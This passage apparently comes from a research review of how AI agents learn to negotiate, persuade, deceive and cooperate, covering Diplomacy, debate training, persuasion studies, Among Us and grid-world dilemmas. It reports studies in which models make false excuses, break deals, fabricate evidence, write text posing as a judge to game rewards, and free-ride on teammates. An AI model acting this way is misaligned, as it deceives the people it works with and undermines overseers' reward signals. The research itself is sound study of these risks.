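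Some of the evidence on the other side comes from Zijlstra, who worked on CICERO. He says that when CICERO had decided to attack an ally, its language model wrote honest messages about the attack. The filter rejected them all because sending them would have been a strategic mistake, so the ally received no message. On the next turn, CICERO quite often opened with something like, "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time." Players often accepted the excuse and kept working with CICERO.

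The excuse was false, and it helped CICERO. CICERO probably learned it from the human games, where people make such excuses after a silence. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites CICERO as an example of how hiding information can emerge from learning. But according to Zijlstra, the silence came from a filter the developers had designed.

People also suspected that 14.4% of CICERO's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of each other's. This is weak evidence that CICERO lied more, because people were very bad at spotting lies. They told each other 45 lies and suspected 162 messages, but only five of those 162 were lies.

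The two sides disagree more about what honesty requires than about the facts. CICERO rarely announced a move it did not intend to make. But it could change its plan after making a promise without saying so, and it made false excuses afterwards. An ally who relied on it could be badly misled without being told anything false about its plans. The developers built in CICERO's truthfulness, so it provides little evidence of what agents learn from reward.

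People lied in about 5% of their messages to CICERO, compared with about 2% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players did not expect CICERO to hold a grudge.

### When does it pay to keep a promise?

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, tested how much agents gain from holding grudges. They started with DeepMind agents that had learned to play Diplomacy without talking, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. They froze these agents' networks and added a program for making contracts about the next turn. In one version, two agents could only agree not to attack each other. In the other, they agreed on exact moves for all their units. The agents simulated the possible results of various contracts to look for ones that benefited both sides.

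Agents that could make binding contracts won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. The more sophisticated type of these "deviators" chose its best move assuming that its partner would keep the deal, and it won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

The researchers tried two defences against deviators, the agents that broke deals. Some agents stopped making deals with anyone who had broken one, which reduced the deviators' advantage. Others punished the deviator for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the deviator's. When most agents were punishers, deviators won less often than punishers did.

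Kramár and colleagues built a smarter deviator that kept every contract until the gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate. They tuned these two thresholds so that it won as often as possible against six punishers. The best version kept at least 99.7% of its contracts. When it broke one, it did so on average around turn 82 in games that lasted about 101 turns, or turn 93 of 110 when contracts specified exact moves. It won 1% to 2% more often than the punishers. Human players also sometimes keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

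The experiment shows that a purely selfish agent will keep nearly all its promises if the others punish betrayal. Kramár and colleagues programmed the punishment, however, and the tuned deviator learned only its two thresholds, so the experiment does not show that agents learn to punish. Punishing also puts the punisher at some disadvantage. They found that their population was only close to stable, so agents that kept learning might gradually stop punishing and then start breaking contracts themselves.

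### Language models in a simpler game of conquest

Diplomacy rewards tactical calculation so heavily that it can hide differences in negotiating skill. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, therefore designed a simpler game based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. They can negotiate in private and place troops on an opponent's territory to help that opponent, but no deal is binding. The study tests existing models and does not train any.

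Forty people played 82 games in total, each game against three language-model agents. O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with a mix of six models and no people. The people won 41.5% of their games, while the models playing from the same seats won 22.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, won 44.6%, about as often as the people.

People bargained harder than the models, accepting deals without a counteroffer 56.3% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the mixed models and 79.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference from the mixed models could be chance (p = 0.057), but the difference from Gemini is clear. People also rarely promised troops to an opponent, doing so in about one in 16 deals, compared with more than one in three for the mixed models.

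People followed through on 65.4% of their agreements and the mixed models on 70.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed through on 77.7%, significantly more than people, although its private reasoning showed an intention to deceive in 31% of its negotiations.

O'Neill and colleagues next changed how one agent in each game negotiated, using 162 starting positions.

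| Change to the agent | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| Cannot negotiate | 12.3% |
| Told to deal with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| Told to negotiate aggressively | 30.9% |
| Told to seek more support | 30.9% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

An agent that could not negotiate won about half as often. The prompt to deceive gave the highest win rate, but its lead over the other two successful prompts was about three games. It raised the share of negotiations with deception from 21% to 83%, while the share of agreements that the agent kept fell only from 71% to 62%. The opponents were other language models that had not been instructed to punish betrayal, much like the trusting agents in Kramár and colleagues' experiment. No one has tested whether deception would also help an agent win against people, or against opponents who remember it from earlier games.

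### Training a language model on the full game

More recently, *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model to make Diplomacy's strategic decisions. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets any language model play the full game, including the conversations. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this software to train a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, at a cost of about $30,000. Unlike CICERO's language model, this one learned from the results of games in which it talked to the other players.

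The reward was mostly for territory, with 1 point for each supply centre gained and a small bonus for holding more centres than at the start. The agent also earned 0.02 points for each message it sent while players were planning their moves. Yan and colleagues compared two training runs, one that improved and one that stalled. The stalled agent never learned to properly use the command that ends a phase of the game, so the difference had little to do with diplomacy.

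The successful agent increasingly negotiated in the persona of Napoleon, used royal titles, and proposed dividing the map into spheres of influence. Late in training, it began to send the same message repeatedly, which earned it points without helping it negotiate. It also began to write duplicate entries in its private diary, although these earned nothing.

Some of the new habits may have been useful. Yan and colleagues described ten of them, including building coalitions and returning favours, in the prompt of an untrained model playing France. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, with ten games in each condition. The prompt contained all ten habits, so it's unclear which helped, or whether the social ones did.

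There is no good evidence on whether the agent became less trustworthy. According to a language model's summary of the training run, deception may have increased, but people given this hint got worse at telling late excerpts from early ones. The excerpts were only 250 tokens long, perhaps too short to contain both a promise and the breaking of it. Yan and colleagues did not measure how often the agent kept its promises.

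## What happens when agents are rewarded for persuading?

CICERO learned to talk by imitating people, and the Qwen3 model that trained on full Diplomacy earned most of its points for territory. Other researchers have tied the reward directly to what a listener believes or chooses after the agent speaks. The agent then learns to use whatever persuades that listener, which may be good evidence, sheer volume or an invented fact. What it learns depends largely on who the listener is and whether anyone else can contradict it.

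### A judge who hears both sides

Debate training goes back to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei for supervising AI systems on questions the supervisor could not answer alone. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. The hope is that each debater will find the flaws in the other's case, and that the judge can recognise a flaw once someone has pointed it out.

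*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates can help the judge find the right answer. The debaters answered questions about short stories that they could read in full, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. They gave their opening speeches at the same time, and then each gave a second speech after reading the other's first. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, picked a winner and gave its confidence. It had been trained beforehand on verdicts by people, because the standard version agreed with a debater who argued unopposed 72% of the time.

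The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which began by imitating debates between people and between GPT-4 models. It then debated against itself. At each turn of one side, the program sampled two speeches and played out the debate from both. A speech's score, r, was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. The model then trained on these pairs of speeches with a variant of direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two alternatives more likely relative to the worse one. Leaving aside a small imitation term, the training aims for

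$$\frac{\pi(y_0)\,/\,\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} = e^{\gamma\,(r_0 - r_1)/\beta}$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives to speech y, and π_ref(y) is that probability before this training. The constants γ and β were 7 and 0.5. If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and another leaves it 50% confident, training should multiply the ratio of the first speech's probability to the second's by about 16.

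A debater earns the same reward for winning whether its answer is right or wrong. Arnesen and colleagues used the right answers only afterwards, to check the judge. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge was also right 4 percentage points more often when it heard the fully trained debaters than when it heard debaters trained only by imitation.

For comparison, the researchers trained an advocate, which they call a consultant, to persuade the same judge without an opponent. It argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judge sided with it in 36% of cases before this training and in about 50% afterwards, but became no more accurate.

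After self-play, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this figure varied a lot, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated quotations from its first. Versions of the debater that did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which was not used in training (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for the consultant was only 0.51, so some of what it learned probably worked only on the judge it had trained with.

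A likely explanation is that simple rhetorical tricks, such as confident repetition, work equally well for true and false answers. An advocate arguing alone gets the full benefit of such a trick, but when both sides can use it, neither gains an advantage and the judge has to decide on other grounds.

Rebuttal mattered less than the original proposal suggests. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% when it read consultants for both sides together, and 77% in debates. Debates with one round of speeches, and so no chance to reply, worked as well as those with two. Most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing the best evidence for each answer. This may be specific to reading comprehension tasks, where the judge's main disadvantage is not having the text.

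### What the critic learns

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since tried debate on mathematics problems, where there is no hidden text to quote. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdict supplies the reward. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and its reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that were in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which attacked the solution and received the remaining share.

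Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse. The model learned to add text posing as the judge, and 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The gain is small, but accuracy stayed near its peak, which is valuable because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

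In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it earned points only when the judge rejected the solution.

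Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. An opponent therefore protects the judge from a debater's tricks only if the opponent's own tricks don't work.

### An audience that never learns the truth

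In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to persuade readers who had no critic to help them, as is usually the case for shoppers reading an advertisement. The models wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates for Congress, and social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom read two messages, commented on them and chose one. They did not see the product description, candidate biography or article behind the messages, so they had little chance of noticing an invented detail.

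The models learned by imitating the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, text feedback, they also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then compared the messages with their sources and flagged false or misleading content.

El and Zou's headline figures are a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The first two pairs combine results from different models or training methods, so the table gives pairs in which both results come from the same model trained with text feedback. An untrained model would win 50% of the time against itself.

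| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3 | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama 3.1 | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen3 | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama 3.1 | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen3 | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama 3.1 | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content increased in five of the six cases, even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as made of a "soft and flexible silicone material" that the product description never mentioned. One post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article reported at least 78. Campaign statements also became more populist, with more talk of enemies attacking the Constitution.

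Most of the absolute changes are small. Qwen3's misleading sales pitches, for example, rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 13. Llama's posts became more popular and less misleading at the same time, so winning an audience doesn't always require more falsehood. Still, instructions to be truthful offered limited protection once the training favoured whatever the audience liked. These results don't establish whether such a model also becomes less honest outside the market it trained in.

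### Would real people reward the same things?

GPT-4o mini may rate exaggeration more highly than real shoppers or voters would, or favor text that resembles its own. El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches by asking people which of two descriptions made them more likely to buy the product. People chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated result.

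This is good evidence that the gain in sales was real. It doesn't show that people would have pushed the training towards false claims, and El and Zou did not repeat the test for elections or social media. They also tried another simulated audience, described by age, income and education instead of biographies. Populism and deceptive marketing again increased, by 19% and 18% on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. So at least some of the original increases depended on how the researchers described the audience.

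Much larger experiments have used real people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, covering 707 political issues in total. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. On each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This step did not change the chatbot's weights, so the chatbot did not learn to write more persuasive replies.

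For two Llama models, this selection increased opinion change by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. It raised the persuasive effect of the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, at least as large as the effect of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the models only to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect on persuasion but made their claims more accurate by 4.9 points.

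Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims a model made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Of the eight strategies they put in the prompts, arguing with facts and evidence was the most effective. Under that prompt, however, only 62% of the claims made by a newer version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The false claims therefore seem to be a by-product of making many claims, rather than the reason people are persuaded.

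Human listeners may also do little to discourage false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters. When the researchers limited the models to human typing speed and message length, the models no longer had a lead over debaters who had practised against them. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the other side had lied, and false claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones.

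El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrication because they know things that a simulated audience does not. These conversations give little support to that idea, at least for strangers discussing politics in a paid study. A reward measured straight after a conversation also doesn't capture whether the effect lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

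Using AI models in place of human judges can also underestimate how well people judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no special training, debated little-known scientific topics. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single advocate did not help. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) may explain the mixed results. According to Kenton and colleagues, it found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

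The use of simulated audiences therefore casts more doubt on exact figures, such as the size of the increase in disinformation, than on the general mechanism, since real listeners also failed to notice false claims. El and Zou also point out that if people leave their shopping to AI assistants, the real audience will be a language model.

### Persuading teammates who want the truth

In social deduction games, most players want to find out the truth and a few want to hide it. Sarkar, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a text version of one such game, Among Us, for *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Four crewmates and one impostor move between rooms. The crewmates carry out tasks while the impostor tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, the survivors each speak twice and then vote to eject someone. The crewmates win if they finish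 the tasks or eject the impostor.

A reward for winning says little about which message helped. A crewmate may argue well and lose because the others voted badly. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two training signals for the discussions. After every message, the program asked each crewmate whom it would vote for. The listening signal trained the crewmate to give the real impostor a higher probability. The speaking signal rewarded whoever had just spoken for the change in the crewmates' combined belief:

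$$r = B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}, \qquad B = \sum_k p_k(\text{impostor})$$

Here p is the probability that living crewmate k would vote for the real impostor. If p starts at 0.25 for each of three crewmates and a message raises it to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the total rises from 0.75 to 1.2 and the speaker receives a reward of 0.45. The impostor trained on the opposite reward.

With both signals, the crewmates won twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from training them to listen. The speaking reward added relatively little, and models trained to listen already shared their suspicions without it. The doubled win rate is therefore mainly evidence that agents can learn to make sense of a discussion, and only weak evidence that they learned to persuade. The crewmates' skill held up against opponents that adapted, since they still won 51% to 56%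 of games after several rounds of training against new impostors.

The trained crewmates accused suspects and gave reasons, for example that Green had left the room where the body was, but they sometimes made up the evidence. The speaking reward depended on whether the others ended up suspecting the right player. This did not ensure honest arguments, because a false sighting of the real impostor could raise suspicion as well as a true one.

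Training all the crewmates at once sometimes taught them to stay silent, so that only the impostor spoke, and then to vote out the speaker. This strategy won nearly every game until the impostor adapted, and it would fail with any teammate who didn't know the rule. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate frozen during training, much as Lewis and colleagues had frozen a negotiating partner to keep their agents speaking English.

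*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness of rewards for winning in other games. In Werewolf, the trained model's average reward reached 0.88 at one point but ended at 0.38, where 1 means winning every game. Rewarding the model for identifying hidden roles worked better, improving a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. Models also learned to steer votes when rewarded directly for doing so, but these gains depended more on the exact reward and set-up. The results are preliminary, as Zhang and colleagues mark one training curve as a placeholder for an unfinished run.

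### Learning when to be persuaded

In Sarkar and colleagues' study, crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support whatever others claimed, so they sometimes believed the impostor. Making them more stubborn would help against impostors but would also make them ignore good evidence from teammates. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) studied this problem with trivia questions in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*.

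Two small models discussed each question. In some turns, a model tried to persuade the other with logic, emotion or claims of authority, and in others it was instructed to be receptive or resistant. The program generated several replies at each turn, so each conversation branched into a tree. It gave a reply one point if its answer was correct, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed it. A reply such as "I disagree" could therefore score well without containing an answer if it led to a correct one later. Comparing the scores of replies to the same message produced pairs for preference training, including examples of a model rightly holding its ground and rightly giving way.

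Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models on either kind of example alone and on an equal mix of both. They then tested whether a model would keep a right answer when the other side argued for a wrong one, and give up a wrong answer when the other side had the right one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Kept a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer | Overall |
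|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Accepting only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Resisting only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |

Training only on examples where holding firm is right, or only on ones where giving way is right, fails because the model can succeed by always disagreeing or always agreeing, without judging the argument. A mix of both rules out these shortcuts, so the model has to compare the answers. It seems to have done so, since Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96% of its decisions to switch or stay from only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other side sounded made no significant difference.

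Training a model only to resist persuasion could make it worse at resisting. The 70-billion-parameter model trained this way kept its right answers less often than the untrained one (50.7% against 54.5%), although results varied widely between runs. In some runs it had learned to refuse to answer. The balanced version kept 80.4% of its right answers. When someone simply asked, "Are you sure?", its accuracy stayed at about 73%, while the untrained model's fell from 73% to 40%.

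Balanced training also made the large model a better teammate. Before balanced training, when it discussed questions with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, the pair's accuracy differed by 8.7 percentage points depending on which model answered first. If the large model went first, the small one often talked it out of a correct answer. After balanced training, the order hardly mattered and average accuracy rose from 71.7% to about 74%.

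All of this relied on scoring the conversations against an answer key, and most political arguments and sales pitches don't have one. The trained model also judged claims by how plausible it already rated them. That works for trivia, where its ratings are often right, but it offers little protection against a falsehood the model already rates as plausible.

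## What did simulated worlds with shared resources show?

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind began training agents in small grid worlds where cooperating or defecting takes hundreds of steps of walking, aiming and collecting, rather than the single move it takes in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent in these worlds has to learn how to cooperate or defect while it learns which earns more reward. Much of the later research on cooperation uses these worlds or others based on them.

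### Gathering and Wolfpack

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) presents the first two games, Gathering and Wolfpack. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and every apple reappears a fixed time after someone takes it. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns nothing directly, but it leaves all the apples to the shooter. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are nearby.

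No single action in these games amounts to cooperation or defection, so Leibo and colleagues classified whole policies by how often an agent fired its beam or how often the wolves hunted alone. They also checked whether the games were social dilemmas. For Gathering, they took peaceful policies from worlds with many apples and aggressive ones from worlds with few, played them against each other, and put the average scores in a two-by-two table. When the scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

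Agents in Gathering fired at each other more often when apples were slow to reappear and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples reappeared faster than one agent could collect them, an agent had nothing to gain from removing its rival.

Agents with larger neural networks also fired more in Gathering, but they hunted alone less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that larger networks help agents learn the harder skill in each game. In Gathering, that skill is hitting a moving target, since an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival. In Wolfpack, it is coordinating with the other wolf. So larger networks didn't make agents more selfish or more cooperative in general.

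Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a longer future makes cooperation worthwhile. Agents in Gathering probably defected more because chasing a rival takes time now and brings rewards later.

Researchers still use Gathering, though not always with agents that learn by playing. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), language models write the agents' policies as computer programs. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* notes that cooperation found this way comes from optimising the group jointly and is not an equilibrium among self-interested agents.

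### How Harvest collapsed

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a world, called Harvest in later work, in which agents can destroy the resource they depend on. A picked apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. The chance per step is 10% with five or more apples nearby, 5% with three or four, and 1% with one or two, so an apple returns after about 10 steps in a full patch and about 100 in a nearly empty one. A patch with no apples left stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

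A single agent alone in this world learned to harvest sustainably. Groups of selfish learners went through three phases:

1. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered at random and then gradually learned to head for the densest patches. Apples stayed plentiful. The agents could remove each other for 25 steps with a beam, but they found no benefit in it and mostly stopped.
2. By then they had become so good at harvesting that the apples could not grow back in time. At the worst point, the stock was gone about halfway through each episode, and agents collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
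3. From about episode 1,500, the agents discovered that removing a rival left more apples for themselves. They began to do so when apples were scarce and later even when they were not. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples survived, and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level.

The recovery therefore came from agents firing the beam at each other rather than from restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents' final policies were much less sustainable. Late in training, using the beam earned an agent more than not using it, whatever the others did, although the group would have collected the most if seven of its members had not used it.

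Exclusion also made outcomes unequal. When only one of twelve agents had the beam, it took over a small territory and kept it well stocked with apples while the others exhausted the supply on most of the map. When every agent had the beam, and walls divided the map into areas with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time.

*Gossip Agents* (2026) still describes Harvest as a game in which selfish learners achieve sustainability by excluding competitors. But in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents trained towards fair outcomes first depleted the apples faster as they learned to harvest, then learned to make them last the whole episode. The beam in that version only moves its target to another spot, so the improvement can't have come from keeping rivals out of the game.

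### Cleanup and free-riding

Harvest requires agents to hold back, whereas Cleanup requires some of them to do unrewarded work. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) trained groups of five agents in both games. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a river some distance away is clean enough. Waste keeps building up in the river, and once it covers 40% of the water, no apples grow. Each episode starts with the river already that dirty, so there is nothing to eat until an agent cleans it. An agent can clear the waste with a cleaning beam, but it earns no reward for this and can't pick apples while it is at the river, so each agent does best if the others clean.

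Agents rewarded only for their own apples did badly at Cleanup. In a 2021 experiment by McKee and colleagues, people could solve it, but only when they could easily see who had contributed. Selfish learning agents failed whether or not they could identify each other.

Current language models also free-ride in a descendant of Cleanup. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), five copies of a model play together and write lessons for themselves after each trial. In one run with GPT-6 Luna, one copy reported eating 39 apples without entering the river, while another had cleared 49 cells of waste and eaten nothing. A copy of GPT-6 Sol wrote of its co-players, "Let them handle most cleaning while I harvest." These notes don't show how common free-riding was.

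### A dislike of unequal outcomes

Hughes and colleagues tried to solve both games by changing what the agents were rewarded for. They borrowed a model from economics in which people dislike having less than others and, usually to a smaller degree, dislike having more. At each step, agent i receives

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j - e_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i - e_j,\,0)$$

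Here r is the points the agent has just earned, N is the number of agents, and e is a running total of an agent's points in which older points gradually count for less. The α term penalises falling behind, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and the β term penalises being ahead, which they compare to guilt. The values that worked best were 5 for α and 0.05 for β. If one agent's running total is 4 and the other four agents have 0, any of those four that has the α term loses 5 points per step, and a leader with the β term loses 0.2.

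In Cleanup, guilt increased cooperation but envy did not. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently and the total harvest was large. Guilt helps because an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty fastest by cleaning, which gives the others more apples. The penalty is also immediate, whereas the harm from a dirty river comes later and is hard to trace to any one action. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared.

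In Harvest, envy worked much better, and one envious agent out of five was enough. Agents in this version could fine each other, which took 1 point from the agent that imposed the fine and 50 from its target. The envious agent fined those that harvested too fast, and they learned to slow down. But each fine destroyed as much value as 51 apples, and the group lost a large part of its gains this way.

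Guilty agents are easy to exploit, because a selfish newcomer can leave them to clean the river. In Cleanup, the method therefore worked only when nearly all the agents were guilty. It also requires every agent to see the others' rewards, which is unrealistic if the agents belong to different owners.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) addresses another weakness of these agents, which compare only past rewards. Its own agents aim to raise the others' future rewards and make them more equal. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) varies how altruistic agents are in Cleanup, now part of Melting Pot, a widely used collection of multi-agent test games.

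### A reward for influencing others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a reward that does not require agents to see each other's scores. They gave an agent a bonus for changing what the others did. For agent k, the bonus is

$$c_k = \sum_{j\neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\,\|\,p(a_j \mid s_j)\big)$$

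The first probability is how likely agent j is to take each action a, given what it observes (s) and what k just did. The second averages that probability over everything k might have done instead. If j has two options and would turn left half the time on average, but turns left 90% of the time after k's actual move, the bonus is 0.37. If k's move makes no difference to j, the bonus is zero.

One agent trained this way in Cleanup moved only when it was going for an apple. Agents at the river could not see the field, but they could tell from this agent's movements whether any apples had grown.

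Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the bonus. The basic one calculates influence directly from the other agents' networks. The second rewards only influence through messages. In the third, each agent learns to predict the others and estimates its own influence. The table shows the group's total score.

| Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own apples only | 89 | 485 |
| Dislike of inequality | 275 | 750 |
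| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat the selfish agents, but none beat the inequality-averse agents in both games. The scores come from the best settings found in a search, with five runs each. Jaques and colleagues left out any Harvest run in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer harvester raised the group's score. Shooting each other had helped Perolat and colleagues' agents in the same way.

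Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence is not always helpful, since chasing another agent away also changes what it does. Rewarding influence through messages is safer, because a listener rewarded only for its own apples can ignore messages that don't help it. Agents that were more open to influence tended to collect more apples, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This gives selfish listeners a reason to pay attention, which Cao and colleagues' negotiators lacked. But the agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that misled others would have lost its influence. The bonus also doesn't protect an agent from outsiders, because it would reward influencing a free-rider just as it would reward influencing a partner.

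### Paying everyone the group total

The most direct remedy is to reward each agent for the apples that all the agents collect. Hughes and colleagues rejected this, partly because an agent that does nothing is still rewarded when the others do well, so it may never learn to contribute. Jaques and colleagues nevertheless got higher totals in both games by giving each agent its own points plus 0.85 times everyone else's.

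However, the apples were divided very unevenly. In Cleanup, Jaques and colleagues found no solution with a total above 20 in which every agent collected something. This doesn't matter if all the agents work for one owner. If each represents a different person, some people get nothing, and they would have good reason to withdraw their agents or retrain them to be selfish. Selfish outsiders can also easily exploit agents that care about the total, as Piche and colleagues found in Trust-and-Split.

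In all three remedies, the researchers chose the agents' rewards. In one of Hughes and colleagues' tests, guilty agents gave away apples although this could only reduce their own harvest. This resembles shared identity, but giving away apples reduced the agents' penalty for being ahead.

Selfish agents also seem unlikely to adopt such rewards by themselves. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes a 2019 experiment in which an evolutionary process adjusted the agents' motives. Altruistic motives did not evolve when selection depended on each agent's own score, but they could evolve when selection linked the fates of group members.

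### Learning to barter

Trade should be easier for selfish agents to learn, because both sides gain at once. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a world called Fruit Market. Half the agents are good at harvesting apples but get 8 points for eating a banana and only 1 for an apple. The other half are good at harvesting bananas and get the higher reward for apples. Agents can offer up to three of one fruit for up to three of the other. An apple farmer who trades three apples for one banana still gives up only 3 points and gains 8, so the rewards don't determine a particular price.

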